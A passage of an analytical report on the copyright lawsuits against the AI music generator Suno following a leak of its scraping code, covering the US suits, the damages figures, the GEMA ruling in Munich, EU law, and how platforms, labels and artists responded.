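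The number of works could also fall. The statute treats all the parts of a compilation as one work, and in *Bryant v. Media Right Productions* (2010) the appeals court in New York applied this rule to music albums. If a court counted albums instead of songs, and Suno had copied ten of the listed songs from each album, the ceiling for the second suit would drop to about $900 million. The labels are better placed in Massachusetts, because the appeals court there asked in a 1993 case about television episodes whether each part had economic value of its own, and people buy and stream songs individually.

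Finally, Suno doesn't have $9 billion, which is about thirty years of its revenue at the mid-2026 rate and well above the $5.4 billion at which investors valued the company. A judgment near the ceiling would bankrupt Suno before the labels collected most of it. The figure mainly affects settlement talks, where the labels can cite it as the worst case. Those talks had reportedly stalled by the time of the labels' request in May, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG and Sony seek to add 61000 copyrighted works to Suno lawsuit*.

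### Suits by independents before the leak

Smaller companies and musicians had started suing Suno well before July 2026, mostly with much less evidence than the labels. In November 2025, early in Tony Justice's case, Suno called his complaint speculative. MLex's *Suno files reply in support of dismissing US copyright claims* (2025) reports that Suno objected that he had not identified any Suno songs substantially similar to his eight works. Saylor narrowed the case in August 2026 but kept the circumvention claim, relying on his ruling for the labels two days earlier. The labels had obtained the evidence behind that ruling through discovery, so Justice benefited from it too.

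Nine musicians and a company called Attack the Sound filed another proposed class action in Illinois in October 2025, *Woulard v Suno Complaint* (2025).

Poseidon Wave Media, the company behind the instrumental duo The American Dollar, sued Suno on 12 May 2026. It says Suno nearly eliminated the duo's licensing income, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno sued by Poseidon Wave Media*. If the duo can document this, it would be the kind of market harm that matters for fair use. The company argued in *Poseidon v Suno* (2026) that it was "obvious" what Suno had copied, and repeated a sentence from the labels' complaint almost word for word. This suggests that outsiders had little evidence two months before the leak.

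Jamendo was in a stronger position when it sued on 29 June, because it could point to a specific research dataset with a non-commercial licence. The leak came after the suit, but it supports the claim that Suno had Jamendo's music.

### Round Hill, Gerencia and the claims against Bright Data

Round Hill Music was the first rights owner to base a complaint on the leaked code. It sued Suno on 17 August over 500 compositions, including "Iris" by the Goo Goo Dolls and "Total Eclipse of the Heart". The complaint repeats the leaked YouTube Music figures of more than two million clips and 113,879 hours, according to Music Business Worldwide's *5 things to know about Round Hill’s Suno and Anthropic lawsuits*.

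Round Hill also sued Bright Data, whose proxies Suno apparently used. Music Business Worldwide's *Round Hill sues Suno and Anthropic for up to 1bn apiece* reports that, according to Round Hill, no outsiders knew of Bright Data's role until 404 Media's article. This is the leak's clearest effect on any of the lawsuits, since without the leak Round Hill would have been unlikely to single out Bright Data from all the companies that sell proxies.

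One of the 500 songs, James Brown's "I Got You (I Feel Good)", is also in the labels' first suit. Universal is suing over Brown's recording in Massachusetts, and Round Hill is suing over the composition in California. If Suno copied a single audio file of the song, it could owe damages to both companies in separate courts.

At $150,000 each, the 500 songs come to $75 million. Reaching the headline figure of $1 billion would take almost 6,700 songs. According to iMusician's *Round Hill Suno Anthropic copyright infringement lawsuit*, Round Hill calls its list "a prioritized bellwether", a sample meant to show how a larger group of claims would turn out. The $1 billion presumably includes songs that Round Hill has not yet listed.

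Gerencia 360 Music, a regional Mexican music label, followed with its own lawsuit on 31 August, using the same lawyer, Richard Busch. Its complaint cites "publicly available sources" for the allegation that Bright Data's tools helped Suno scrape music. That allegation almost certainly came from the leak, if Round Hill is right that Bright Data's role was unknown before then. Gerencia also relies on The Atlantic's searchable databases, which list many of the label's songs.

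Interspace Music's *Gerencia 360 Sues Suno and Bright Data Over Copyright Infringement* puts Gerencia's claim at more than $165 million for 444 works. The maximum for wilful infringement of that many works is $66.6 million, so well over half of the total must come from other claims, possibly including those against Bright Data.

On 19 October both companies dropped Bright Data from their suits, leaving Suno as the only defendant, according to PayAuthors' *Round Hill Music and Gerencia 360 Music drop web-scraping company Bright Data* (2026). The companies gave no reason in their one-page notices and did not mention a settlement. They can sue Bright Data again because they dropped it "without prejudice".

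One possible reason is that the claims were difficult to win. A company that supplies a tool isn't normally liable for a customer's infringement unless it encouraged the infringement or the tool has hardly any other use. Round Hill made the second argument, alleging that Bright Data's services to Suno "are only good for copyright infringement". But proxies have lawful uses too, and the leaked code doesn't show what Bright Data knew about Suno's downloads. The plaintiffs also give up less by dropping the company because they can still demand its records as evidence against Suno.

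### Reservoir and its two damages figures

Two days later, Busch filed a suit on behalf of Reservoir, a publisher whose catalogue includes Joni Mitchell's "Both Sides Now" and Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire". This complaint again describes Bright Data's tools at length but names only Suno as a defendant (Rijo, 2026, *Reservoir sues Suno for $157.5m over 1,050 songs in AI training data*).

News reports put Reservoir's claim at either $157.5 million or about $186 million. Both are right. The smaller number covers only copyright infringement, and the larger one adds two other claims:

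| Claim | Maximum per composition | Total for 1,050 |
|---|---|---|
| Wilful infringement | $150,000 | $157.5 million |
| Circumvention (Section 1201) | $2,500 | $2.625 million |
| Removal of rights information (Section 1202) | $25,000 | $26.25 million |
| **All three** | | **$186.375 million** |

Section 1202 forbids removing information such as a song's title, writer or owner. Damages apply per violation, so the totals assume one violation per composition. The totals are also maximums, for the same reasons as in the labels' suits.

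Reservoir cites 404 Media's report to claim that Suno used Bright Data's proxies to scrape "millions of songs and lyrics" from YouTube Music, Deezer and Genius, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno and Anthropic sued by Reservoir* (2026). The claim goes further than the report, which connected the proxies only with YouTube. The complaint also includes a count of 2,057,486 artist records from the code for YouTube Music. An artist record isn't a song, so the count doesn't help establish that Suno copied "Ring of Fire".

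To fill that gap, Reservoir relies on Suno's 2024 statement that it trained on "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet, and argues that its own songs were almost certainly among them. The inference is strong for famous songs. But in the same sentence, Suno said that it had respected paywalls and passwords, and Reservoir alleges that it did not. Reservoir is therefore asking the court to believe what Suno said about the amount of music it used, but not what it said about respecting access restrictions. That isn't unreasonable, because people are more believable when they admit something against their own interest.

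Reservoir could soon need the leak much less. It wants Suno to account for all its training data and scraping, according to PayAuthors' *Reservoir also sues Suno over 1,050 compositions* (2026). Even if the court doesn't order a full account, discovery could establish which of the 1,050 songs in its lawsuit Suno had.

### The Elvis and Eminem suits

On 6 November, Elvis Presley's estate and several music publishers sued Suno in California for infringing copyrights and for using Presley's name, image and likeness (Henderson, 2026, *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator*). The owners of many of Eminem's songs sued separately the same day. The plaintiffs want hundreds of millions of dollars in statutory damages, according to Law360's *Suno Accused Of 'Breathtaking' Elvis, Eminem IP Infringement*.

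*Elvis & Eminem v. Suno* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) counts 859 compositions in the Presley suit and 269 in the Eminem suit, and lists leaked source code among the evidence behind such complaints. The chatbot ChatGPT-6 wrote the analysis that Hetzscholdt published, so these details need checking against the complaints. The counts are at least plausible, because at Reservoir's rates for the three copyright claims, the combined 1,128 compositions would come to about $200 million, which fits Law360's description of the two suits together.

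The 859 compositions include some that are not Presley songs, such as "Let's Twist Again", which Chubby Checker made famous and another plaintiff controls. The estate's own claims are mostly about Presley's voice and identity, and depend on what Suno generates rather than where it got its recordings. If the complaint does use the leak, it probably helps the publishers more than the estate.

### Whether these companies would have sued anyway

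Round Hill and Reservoir probably would have sued Suno without the leak. Each sued Anthropic on the same day it sued Suno, and the leak contained nothing about Anthropic, so both were evidently ready to sue AI companies over training data. The leak gave them a more detailed complaint against Suno and, for two months, a second company to sue.

The leak was particularly useful to music publishers. The labels' fingerprinting had identified recordings, but publishers own compositions. The leaked code names a site from which Suno took lyrics, and a publisher can complain about copied lyrics even if it can't prove which recording of the song Suno had.

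The three-year limit on copyright claims may also explain why so many suits were filed between August and November. Suno opened its trial version in July 2023 and must have copied some music before that, so by the summer of 2026 anyone who waited longer risked losing claims over the earliest copying. Round Hill argues that important evidence emerged only recently. If a court counts the three years from discovery of the infringement, Round Hill could use the leak as a convenient starting date.

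### The musicians' identity suit

Jason Isbell, David Lowery and other musicians sued Suno in August, soon after the leak, but their suit has little to do with it. They sued under laws that protect people's names and identities, and they make no copyright claim. They accuse Suno of building its model to "index musicians by name" so that it could generate new music in their style, according to Complete Music Update's *Latest Suno lawsuit accuses AI company of violating the publicity rights* (2026). They don't claim to own a genre or a style. They argue that a label's licence for a recording doesn't include the performer's identity, so the suit could succeed even if Suno had bought every recording it trained on.

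The leaked code might still be useful to the musicians. If Suno saved two million artist records from YouTube Music, as Reservoir alleges, they could ask what it did with the names. The answer may be innocent, since a scraper needs a list of artists to find their songs. Suno also says it doesn't use artist names as a category of training metadata.

Suno tried to have the case dismissed, arguing in part that the original four plaintiffs could not sue under the laws of states where they did not live. On 24 November, sixteen more plaintiffs joined, including The Chicks and the estates of Willie Colón and Sam Moore. The suit now relies on publicity laws in 14 states and Puerto Rico, and on an Illinois law about biometric data such as voiceprints.

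The next day, Judge Angel Kelley denied Suno's motion to dismiss in light of the new complaint, which had replaced the one Suno was challenging. The denial was mostly a formality, and Suno can file another motion. Houghton (2026), in *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal*, nevertheless treated it as a sign that the case is gaining strength.

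## The European cases against Suno

On 31 July 2026, sixteen days after 404 Media's article, the Munich Regional Court I (Landgericht München I, or LG München I) ruled mostly in favour of GEMA, a German music rights organisation that had sued Suno in January 2025. The court rejected Suno's fair use defence, on which no American court had yet ruled. The ruling, LG München I (2026), concerns six well-known songs and versions 3.5 and 4 of Suno's model.

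The leak played no part in the GEMA ruling. The court heard the case on 9 March, four months before the leak, and German courts normally can't consider new facts after the hearing. The judges even disregarded a statement from Suno in April that it no longer kept its models on German servers. They had planned to rule on 12 June but announced on 26 May that they were postponing the ruling for internal administrative reasons (Wieduwilt, 2026, *GEMA vs Suno verdict pushed from June to July 31, 2026*).

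GEMA didn't need the leak either, because Suno had not disputed that it trained on the six songs. Suno told the court that it took them only from YouTube, between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2024. Those dates fit the leaked code.

### Why the case concerns compositions

GEMA is a collecting society, an organisation that licenses music for many songwriters and publishers and shares the money among them. A radio station can get permission for millions of songs from a collecting society instead of writing to each composer. GEMA has more than 100,000 members in Germany, according to its *Court rules in favour of music creators*.

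GEMA made no claim over the recordings because its members own compositions. It sued over the music, but not the lyrics, of "Atemlos durch die Nacht", "Daddy Cool", "Rasputin", "Big in Japan", "Forever Young" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". Suing over compositions made it easier to object to the songs Suno generates, because copyright in a composition also covers new recordings of the melody.

### What the court decided

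| What Suno did | Where | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Copied the songs to train its model | United States | Infringement; not fair use |
| Stored the songs in the model | Germany | Infringement |
| Offered the model to the public | Germany | Infringement, though GEMA lost on one of its two legal grounds |
| Generated tracks resembling the songs | Germany | Infringement by Suno, not by the user who typed the prompt |

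#### The generated tracks

GEMA's staff and lawyers gave Suno each song's title and original lyrics, along with a style such as "80s, Synth pop, male voices". They did not describe the melody, chords or rhythm. They entered the prompt four times for "Mambo No. 5", eight for "Rasputin", 12 for "Forever Young", 14 for "Daddy Cool", 124 for "Big in Japan" and 176 for "Atemlos durch die Nacht". GEMA then submitted one track per song.

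Suno argued that the lyrics had steered the model towards the original tunes, because lyrics fix the number of syllables and where the stresses fall. The judges replied that a composer can set the same words to completely different melodies. They refused Suno's request for a court-appointed expert, and listened to the tracks and compared the scores themselves. In the verse of the "Big in Japan" track, they found a match for every note of the original.

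The 176 attempts weaken GEMA's case less than they might seem to, because a model that had not retained the tune of "Atemlos durch die Nacht" would be very unlikely to reproduce most of it in 176 attempts, or even in many thousands. Suno didn't claim that the resemblance was due to chance.

The number is better evidence of how often an ordinary user would get such a track. GEMA said it had picked the most striking result for each song and that other results infringed too, but it didn't submit those, so the success rate is unknown. This is why GEMA lost on one legal ground, "making available" a work, which means letting people reach it at a time of their choosing. The court decided that a song that may take 176 attempts doesn't qualify.

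#### The songs inside the model

The judges concluded that the model had memorised the six songs. Suno objected that its parameters don't have room for even 1% of the training data. The court considered this irrelevant, since GEMA claimed only that the model contained these six songs.

The court also cited *Bob's Confetti* (2025), in which Roh and colleagues gave music generators nonsense lyrics that sounded like the words of real songs. Suno's model was particularly good at producing music very close to the original songs.

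The judges considered a memorised song a copy in the legal sense. They compared the model to an MP3 file, which discards much of the sound but is still a copy of the song. The comparison is imperfect because an MP3, unlike the model, plays the same song every time, but the court said a copy doesn't have to be easy to play back. Suno had therefore copied the songs in Germany by keeping the model on servers there.

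The High Court in London reached a different conclusion about the image generator Stable Diffusion. It ruled in November 2025 that the model's parameters contain no copies of the pictures it trained on, according to PPC Land. Both courts could be right, since they looked at different models and different evidence.

#### The training in the United States

A German rule lets a collecting society bring all its claims against one infringer in a single court. When lawmakers drafted it in the 1960s, they gave the example of event promoters who travel from town to town. The Munich court applied the rule to copying abroad, which let GEMA sue in Germany over training in the United States. Reed Smith points out that only collecting societies can use it, so it doesn't help a record label or an individual musician.

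The court applied American law to the training and rejected fair use. According to PPC Land, the court found nothing transformative about a model that generates copies of the works it was trained on. It distinguished the American rulings in favor of Anthropic and Meta because the plaintiffs in those cases had not shown that the models reproduced their books.

The court's reasoning on market harm is less convincing. Suno had 2.21 million visitors in October 2024, and the court thought the effect on the market would be significant even if only one prompt in 176 produced a close match. But all 176 prompts contained the lyrics of a famous song. A prompt without such lyrics, such as a request for a funny song about a cat, is much less likely to produce a close match.

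Judge Saylor doesn't have to follow a German court's view of American law. The labels' case also differs because they own recordings, and American law allows others to imitate a recording. Still, GEMA's tracks are evidence that two of Suno's models could reproduce large parts of songs, which would weaken Suno's claim that it extracts only general information about music.

### The penalties and a possible appeal

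The court ordered Suno to stop using the six songs in all four ways, with a fine of up to €250,000 or up to six months' detention for each violation. The part about training will be the hardest to enforce, because Germany can't enforce its judgments in the United States without American consent.

Suno must also tell GEMA how much it used the songs and what it earned from them, and pay damages, though the court has not set an amount. These orders do not cover "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young", apparently because only two of the three writers had authorised GEMA to act. In Germany, their authorisation is enough to stop an infringement but not to collect damages for the whole group.

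Six songs are a tiny part of GEMA's catalogue, so the ruling is probably more useful to it as leverage in negotiating a licence than for the songs themselves. GEMA says that, before it sued, Suno did not respond to its repeated requests to license the songs.

GEMA can enforce the judgment before it becomes final by providing security, which would compensate Suno if an appeal succeeded. The court set the security at €150,000 for each of the four prohibitions, or €600,000 for all of them. JUVE Patent incorrectly reported that the judgment was not yet enforceable.

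Suno can appeal, as Music Business Worldwide's *Suno loses copyright infringement lawsuit brought by GEMA in Germany* noted on the day of the ruling. The law firm CMS's case tracker describes the judgment as not yet final, but it is unconfirmed whether Suno has appealed. An obvious ground for appeal would be whether the prompts were simple. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* summarises the ruling as applying to models that reproduce songs in response to "relatively simple prompts", and Suno says that a song's full lyrics are not a simple prompt.

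GEMA won a similar case against OpenAI over song lyrics in November 2025. OpenAI has appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court, which may consider memorisation before any appeal by Suno reaches a higher court.

### The exception for text and data mining

The European Union has no general fair use doctrine. Its copyright law lists specific exceptions, and the most important one for AI developers covers text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital works to find patterns, trends and correlations. Under Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, even a commercial company may copy works for this purpose without paying, on two main conditions:

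1. The company must have lawful access to the work, for example because the work is freely available online or because the company has a licence or subscription.
2. The rightsholder must not have opted out. For works online, the opt-out has to be in a form that software can read.

The Munich court accepted that the exception applies to AI training and covers the copies a developer makes while assembling its data. But it ruled that the exception does not cover songs that stay in the finished model, because those copies aren't used for any further analysis. The judges added that if developers can't prevent memorisation, the exception doesn't cover training on copyrighted works at all.

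They also found that Suno had no lawful access because it had bypassed YouTube's rolling cipher, which they described as a measure that lets people listen but is meant to stop them downloading. That description would help Suno in an American court, since Section 1201 doesn't forbid bypassing a copy control. German law protects both copy controls and access controls, so the distinction matters much less there.

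Suno could reply that the directive's introduction gives content freely available online as an example of lawful access, and that this includes songs anyone can play on YouTube. The argument is reasonable, but the example fits an ordinary web page better than a site that tries to prevent downloads.

The court did not rely on an opt-out when it rejected the exception. GEMA had declared one in the legal notice on its website. It also argued that YouTube had opted out through its robots.txt file, its terms of use and the cipher. Suno answered that software collecting music from YouTube would never encounter a notice on GEMA's site, and that YouTube, which only has a licence to show the songs, can't opt out for their owners. These arguments would matter more if a developer had lawful access.

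### How the exception might apply to Deezer

That could be true of the 12,287 hours listed under Deezer, the French streaming service. If European law governed the copying, the outcome would depend on how Suno got the audio:

- With a paid subscription, Suno would have had lawful access to listen. Keeping the songs is another matter. If it broke Deezer's encryption to save them, the Munich court's reasoning suggests that it would lose the exception. If it just recorded the sound as it played, it would have a better argument, though it might still have broken Deezer's terms.
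- With free previews, Suno would be in its strongest position, because anyone could play them. The exception would probably cover the copying unless the rightsholders had opted out. The shortness of the clips wouldn't be a defence in itself, since European copyright protects any part of a song that is original.
- If Suno evaded Deezer's controls, it would probably have had no lawful access, so the exception would not apply. The evasion could also be illegal in its own right.

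The leak doesn't show which of these happened. It is not known whether Suno had a Deezer account, whether it saved whole songs, or whether its software checked for opt-outs.

Even which country's law applies is uncertain. Copyright claims generally fall under the law of the country where the copying took place, and that is true even though Deezer is French. Suno trained its models in the United States. If computers there also saved the Deezer files, American law would govern that copying.

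European law could still apply to the finished model. If Suno kept the model on a server in Germany and it had memorised a song from Deezer, Suno would need the songwriter's permission for that copy under the Munich court's reasoning, even if Suno had paid for a Deezer subscription.

### Koda's lawsuit in Denmark

The Danish collecting society Koda sued Suno in Copenhagen in November 2025. The case's current status is unconfirmed. Reed Smith expects the Munich ruling to influence other European disputes, but a Danish court doesn't have to follow it.

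The EU's Court of Justice could settle the shared questions for both countries. The Munich judges refused Suno's request to refer the case there, according to PPC Land. Jamendo, which is based in Luxembourg, sued Suno in the United States rather than in Europe.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act could give rightsholders some of the information that has so far come from the leak. Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 has required companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training. They must also have a policy for complying with copyright law, including rightsholders' opt-outs.

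In the European Commission's template for the summary, large developers list the top 10% of the websites they scraped, by amount of content taken. A summary of the collection in the leaked code would therefore almost certainly include YouTube. It might omit Deezer, which accounts for only about 3% of the listed hours, and it wouldn't have to identify individual songs. It would still be more informative than Suno's California notice for its music models, which lists no websites.

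It is less clear that the duty applies to Suno, because the Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and a model that only makes music may not qualify. Suno still relied on Article 53 in Munich, arguing that a developer who publishes the summary has done everything copyright law requires. The judges rejected this because the summary is meant to help rightsholders enforce their rights, so publishing one can't replace their permission.

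Even if the Act covers Suno, it gives models released before August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. Those models include versions 3.5 and 4, the two at issue in the GEMA case. Version 5 came out in September 2025, so it doesn't get the extra time.

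## How platforms, labels and artists responded

By early December 2026, no public statement on the scraping had surfaced from most of the companies named in the leaked code, including YouTube, Deezer, Genius, Pond5 and Freesound. Some may have complained to Suno privately. The angriest quotations in news reports about the leak often predate it.

### YouTube

YouTube's terms of service forbid downloading videos without permission, except where YouTube offers a download button. They also forbid automated tools such as scrapers, with a limited exception for search engines. Bloomberg Law's *Record Labels Ask to Add ‘Stream Ripping’ Claim in AI Music Suit* (2025) noted that the ban covers stream ripping. Suno's use of YT-DLP therefore almost certainly broke the terms, whatever a court decides about Section 1201.

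YouTube has publicly applied this rule to AI companies before. In April 2024 its chief executive, Neal Mohan, told Bloomberg that using YouTube videos to train Sora, OpenAI's video generator, would be a "clear violation" of YouTube's terms. That December YouTube added a setting, off by default, that lets creators allow outside companies to train on their videos.

YouTube relies mostly on technical enforcement. In late 2025, for example, it made changes that forced YT-DLP's developers to rework their program. It has also occasionally threatened legal action, as it did in 2012 against the operator of YouTube-MP3, a site that turned videos into audio files, but record labels brought the lawsuit that shut the site down, four years later. By early December 2026, no lawsuit by Google, YouTube's owner, against an AI developer for downloading videos had surfaced. According to Music Business Worldwide,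 404 Media had previously reported that Nvidia and Runway also scraped YouTube, and in both cases the lawsuits came from others.

One explanation for this restraint is that Google trains on YouTube too. The New York Times reported in April 2024 that some Google employees knew OpenAI had harvested YouTube videos but didn't stop it, because Google had used their transcripts for its own models and a complaint might have caused an outcry over that.

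Google also has a music generator, Lyria, and independent musicians have sued the company for allegedly training it on songs from YouTube (OECD, *Google Sued Over Alleged Unauthorized AI Training on YouTube Music*, 2026). About a week after the leak, Google argued in that case that the musicians had chosen to distribute their work under terms that give the company a broad licence (MLex, *Google files reply for dismissing musicians' US copyright claims over YouTube uploads*, 2026). The musicians say the terms allow use "in connection with the service" and that this does not cover training a competing generator (MLex, *Musicians defend US claims against Google over YouTube uploads*, 2026).

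Google could sue Suno without contradicting itself, because Google claims a licence from the people who upload music and Suno has no such licence. But if Google sued now, the musicians who are suing it would quote anything it said about the harm of unlicensed training.

The legal obstacles to a YouTube lawsuit are more serious. YouTube doesn't own most of the music on its site, so it generally can't sue for copyright infringement. It could sue for breach of its terms, but courts have ruled that copyright law overrides some contract claims about copying. X lost to Bright Data partly for that reason, and Google itself has won a case under the same rule.

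In that case, Genius accused Google of copying lyrics from its site into search results. Genius had planted a pattern of straight and curly apostrophes that spelled "red handed" in Morse code, and the pattern turned up in Google's results. An appeals court in New York still ruled for Google in 2022, because Genius was in effect trying to enforce a copyright that belonged to other people. Suno could cite that decision if YouTube sued over its terms of service.

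Google could instead sue under Section 1201, as it sued SerpApi over Google's search results. That suit shows Google is willing to sue scrapers, but a judge dismissed it in July 2026 with permission to refile. Universal and Sony are already litigating over the rolling cipher at their own expense, so Google has little reason to do it for them. All this explains fairly well why Google hasn't sued, but the dispute over Lyria seems the more likely reason YouTube hasn't even repeated what Mohan said in 2024.

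YouTube announced new rules on AI music on 4 December 2026, but they cover uploaded songs, not how AI companies get their training data. According to Flynn's *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music* (2026), fully AI-generated songs will no longer earn a share of subscription money, though they can still earn advertising revenue. A new tool will also detect AI imitations of singers' voices, and singers can ask YouTube to remove the imitations. YouTube said it wanted to "reduce the spread of low quality tracks generated by AI", according to Stereogum's *YouTube Demonetizes AI Music* (2026).

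The streaming service Tidal will ban fully AI-generated tracks from 9 December. YouTube isn't banning AI music, and Waleed Diab, who runs its business development for recorded music, told Flynn that the company prefers "guardrails" to removing content.

The new payout rule could affect the argument about market dilution. In the earlier royalty pool example, a label's income fell from $100,000 to $90,000 when listeners switched a tenth of their listening to AI songs. If the streaming service leaves the AI plays out of the calculation, the label has 22.5 million of the remaining 225 million plays, and its income returns to $100,000.

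Suno could therefore argue that streaming services can prevent this kind of harm themselves. The labels could answer with YouTube's own remark, quoted in the headline of Constantin (2026), that AI music was "pulling money away from human artists". YouTube's rule also works only on songs it recognises as fully AI-generated.

### Deezer

Deezer had publicly opposed unlicensed training well before the leak. In September 2025 it described itself as the only streaming platform to have signed the global statement on AI training, a petition that calls the unlicensed use of creative works a major threat to the people who made them (Deezer, 2025). No Deezer statement about the 12,287 hours in Suno's files has surfaced, which is a little surprising given that position.

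Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, gave a radio interview about AI music six days after 404 Media's article. The summary in RTL's *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026) is about the 90,000 AI songs that arrive on Deezer each day and the company's assurance that it filters 99.9% of them.

That is up by half since January, when Deezer (2026) reported about 60,000 a day, or 39% of all new music delivered to the service. Few people seem to listen to these tracks. They accounted for at most 3% of streams, and in some months of 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent, meaning that somebody had used software to play the songs and collect royalties. If both figures peaked in the same month, genuine listening to AI songs would have been about 0.45% of all streams that month.

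To identify AI-generated music, Deezer relies mainly on a detector that learns from examples of a generator's output. Music Business Worldwide reported that, according to Deezer, the detector identifies tracks from models such as Suno and Udio with 99.8% accuracy. Deezer labelled more than 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025 and keeps fully AI-generated music out of its recommendations.

Deezer handles so many songs that even a detector with 99.8% accuracy could mislabel many of them. At January's rates, Deezer received roughly 94,000 human-made tracks a day. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.2% of those, Deezer would label about 190 a day as AI and exclude them from recommendations. The published figure may measure only the share of AI tracks the detector catches, in which case the number of false alarms could be much lower or higher.

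Deezer began these measures before the leak, so they were not a response to it. The detector works only on finished songs, so it can identify a track as Suno's output but can't show whether Suno trained on audio from Deezer.

Deezer has continued along the same lines since July. In October it announced a switch, due by the end of the year, that will let users remove AI music from their search results (Boero, 2026, *Marre de la musique générée par IA ?*). In November it published a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, in which 80% wanted labels on AI music and 69% thought fully AI-generated music threatens artists' livelihoods (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). Deezer uses its labelling of AI music as a selling point, so it had an interest in that result.

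### The smaller sources

Genius has good reason to stay out of the dispute. It displays lyrics under licence but doesn't own them, so a claim that Suno broke its terms could fail as its claim against Google did.

Shutterstock, which owns Pond5, has more at stake. It earned $104 million in 2023 from licensing material to AI companies, and Meta had already paid for Pond5's music. A company that sells such licences would normally object if a developer took 62,117 hours of material for free. Shutterstock may be negotiating with Suno, or Suno may have had a licence all along, but there is no public evidence of either.

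Freesound, the International Music Score Library Project (IMSLP) and Jamendo are different because much of their material is free to use on certain conditions. Many contributors use standard licences from the non-profit organisation Creative Commons. These are the most relevant ones:

| Licence | Commercial use | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| CC0 | Allowed | None |
| Attribution (BY) | Allowed | Credit the creator |
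| Attribution-NonCommercial (BY-NC) | Not allowed | Credit the creator |
| Attribution-NonCommercial-NoDerivatives (BY-NC-ND) | Not allowed | Credit the creator and don't share altered versions |

Freesound contributors choose their own licences, and some allow only non-commercial use. Suno sells subscriptions, so it could use only recordings licensed for commercial use, and it might have to credit the people who made them. Its California notice for its music models doesn't credit any of them. 404 Media described a filter for audio that wasn't music, but no filter for licences.

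These conditions apply only where copyright law requires permission. If a court decides that Suno's training was fair use, a non-commercial licence won't by itself make the training unlawful. The licences matter more if Suno loses on fair use, because the company would then have a defence for recordings under CC0 but very little for those under BY-NC.

Jamendo is the exception to the general silence, but it sued two weeks before the leak. It is seeking at least €17.8 million, about €320 for each track in the academic dataset.

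Podcasters have also said little. The published material doesn't name the 420,000 shows that Suno picked out, so podcasters have no way of knowing whether theirs are among them.

### Labels and trade bodies

No new statement from the RIAA, Universal or Sony about the leak had surfaced by early December. Some coverage gave the impression that the RIAA had responded, because Music Business Worldwide and MusicRadar quoted its accusation that Suno had got its copies by "unlawfully 'stream ripping' them" from YouTube. That quotation comes from the labels' proposed complaint of September 2025, ten months before the leak.

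Universal and Sony had little to gain from the leak because they had already inspected Suno's data under a secrecy agreement. Round Hill Music, an independent company, used the leaked figures in its lawsuit.

Other music companies made deals with Suno instead. BMG, a large German-owned label and publisher, licensed its recordings and compositions to Suno on 12 August, four weeks after the leak. BMG said the agreement also settled Suno's earlier use of its music, according to Music Business Worldwide. Believe, a French distributor for independent artists, had joined BMG and Warner as a licensor by September. *Warner, BMG et Believe s'allient autour de l'IA musicale de Suno* (Belfiore, 2026) presented this as happening despite the leak.

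BMG probably began negotiating before July, so the leak may not have prompted the deal, but it evidently didn't deter BMG. A company seeking payment for past copying can use such figures in negotiations, although nothing public shows that BMG did.

### Musicians

There are few reactions from named musicians to the leak itself. TechRadar's headline had critics calling the scraping "staggering theft", but the phrase came from a single Reddit user. Most commenters were not surprised. Another, referring to the large language models behind chatbots, wrote that "this is literally what every LLM in existence has done", which sounds more like resignation than a defence of Suno.

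The strongest criticism from artists came before the leak and was aimed at Suno's whole business. MusicRadar reported that in February 2026 a campaign group called Artists For An Ethical and Sustainable Internet published an open letter, "Say No To Suno". The letter called Suno a "brazen 'smash and grab' platform" that had scraped artists' work and then competed against it.

Musicians had more to react to in June, when The Atlantic published its searchable databases. One musician, who posts as Sophiaaaahjkl;8901, found 138 of her songs in them, "almost my entire catalogue of music", according to Backlist's *The Atlantic’s searchable Suno and Udio training-data database* (2026). She wrote that Suno and Udio had used the songs, though the search result alone doesn't prove that they did.

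The Irish music site Nialler9 wrote in July that the leak strengthened The Atlantic's claims. It does so only in a general way, by confirming that Suno downloaded music from YouTube on a huge scale. Three of The Atlantic's four datasets are lists of links to songs on YouTube or Spotify, from which a developer still has to download the audio, and the leak doesn't show that Suno worked from those lists. Someone who found her songs in the datasets in June therefore learned little more about those songs from the leak.

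Many musicians use Suno. The producer Timbaland began advising the company in October 2024. Telisha Jones, a poet from Mississippi, uses Suno to turn her writing into songs under the name Xania Monet, and signed a record deal in 2025. Suno had already admitted the scale of its training by then, so a more detailed list of websites would probably not have changed their minds about using it.

Neon Music, a small music site, describes songwriters who make demos with Suno and pitch them to human singers without saying they used it. The site doesn't name any of them, so the practice is hard to measure, but these songwriters would have an obvious reason not to comment on the leak.

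A musician can use Suno without believing that training needs no licence. Those arguing publicly for that view have mainly been Suno, which compared training to a kid learning from rock records, and groups such as Authors Alliance that want a broad reading of fair use. No prominent musician appears to have argued for it in response to the leak.

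## What changed in Suno's models and business

On 9 September 2026, eight weeks after the leak, Suno launched a new generation of models called v6 and began retiring all its older ones. Suno had promised both steps before the leak, when it settled with Warner in November 2025.

### The Warner settlement

Warner dropped its lawsuit and became a partner. Suno agreed to launch licensed models in 2026 that would replace all its existing models, according to IBTimes UK's *Warner Music Drops Lawsuit Against Suno*. When Kristin Robinson of Billboard interviewed Shulman early in 2026, she described this as a promise to train only on licensed songs.

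Warner Music Group announced that its artists and songwriters can choose whether Suno may use their names, likenesses, voices and compositions in new AI songs. Warner decided which recordings to hand over for training, so it is less clear how much say its artists had in that.

The deal also introduced paid downloads, according to the law firm CMS, and by September 2026 Suno had capped the number of songs a subscriber can download each month. Labels care about downloads because a song that stays on Suno can't compete for royalties on Spotify or Deezer.

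As part of the settlement, Suno bought Songkick, a concert-discovery service that Warner had owned since 2017, according to Sacra's *Suno Becomes Licensed Music Platform*. Songkick's users follow particular artists, so the service could help Suno sell products built around those artists. How much Suno pays Warner is secret, and Schwarzkopp (2026) wrote in *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell* that nobody outside the deal knows its terms.

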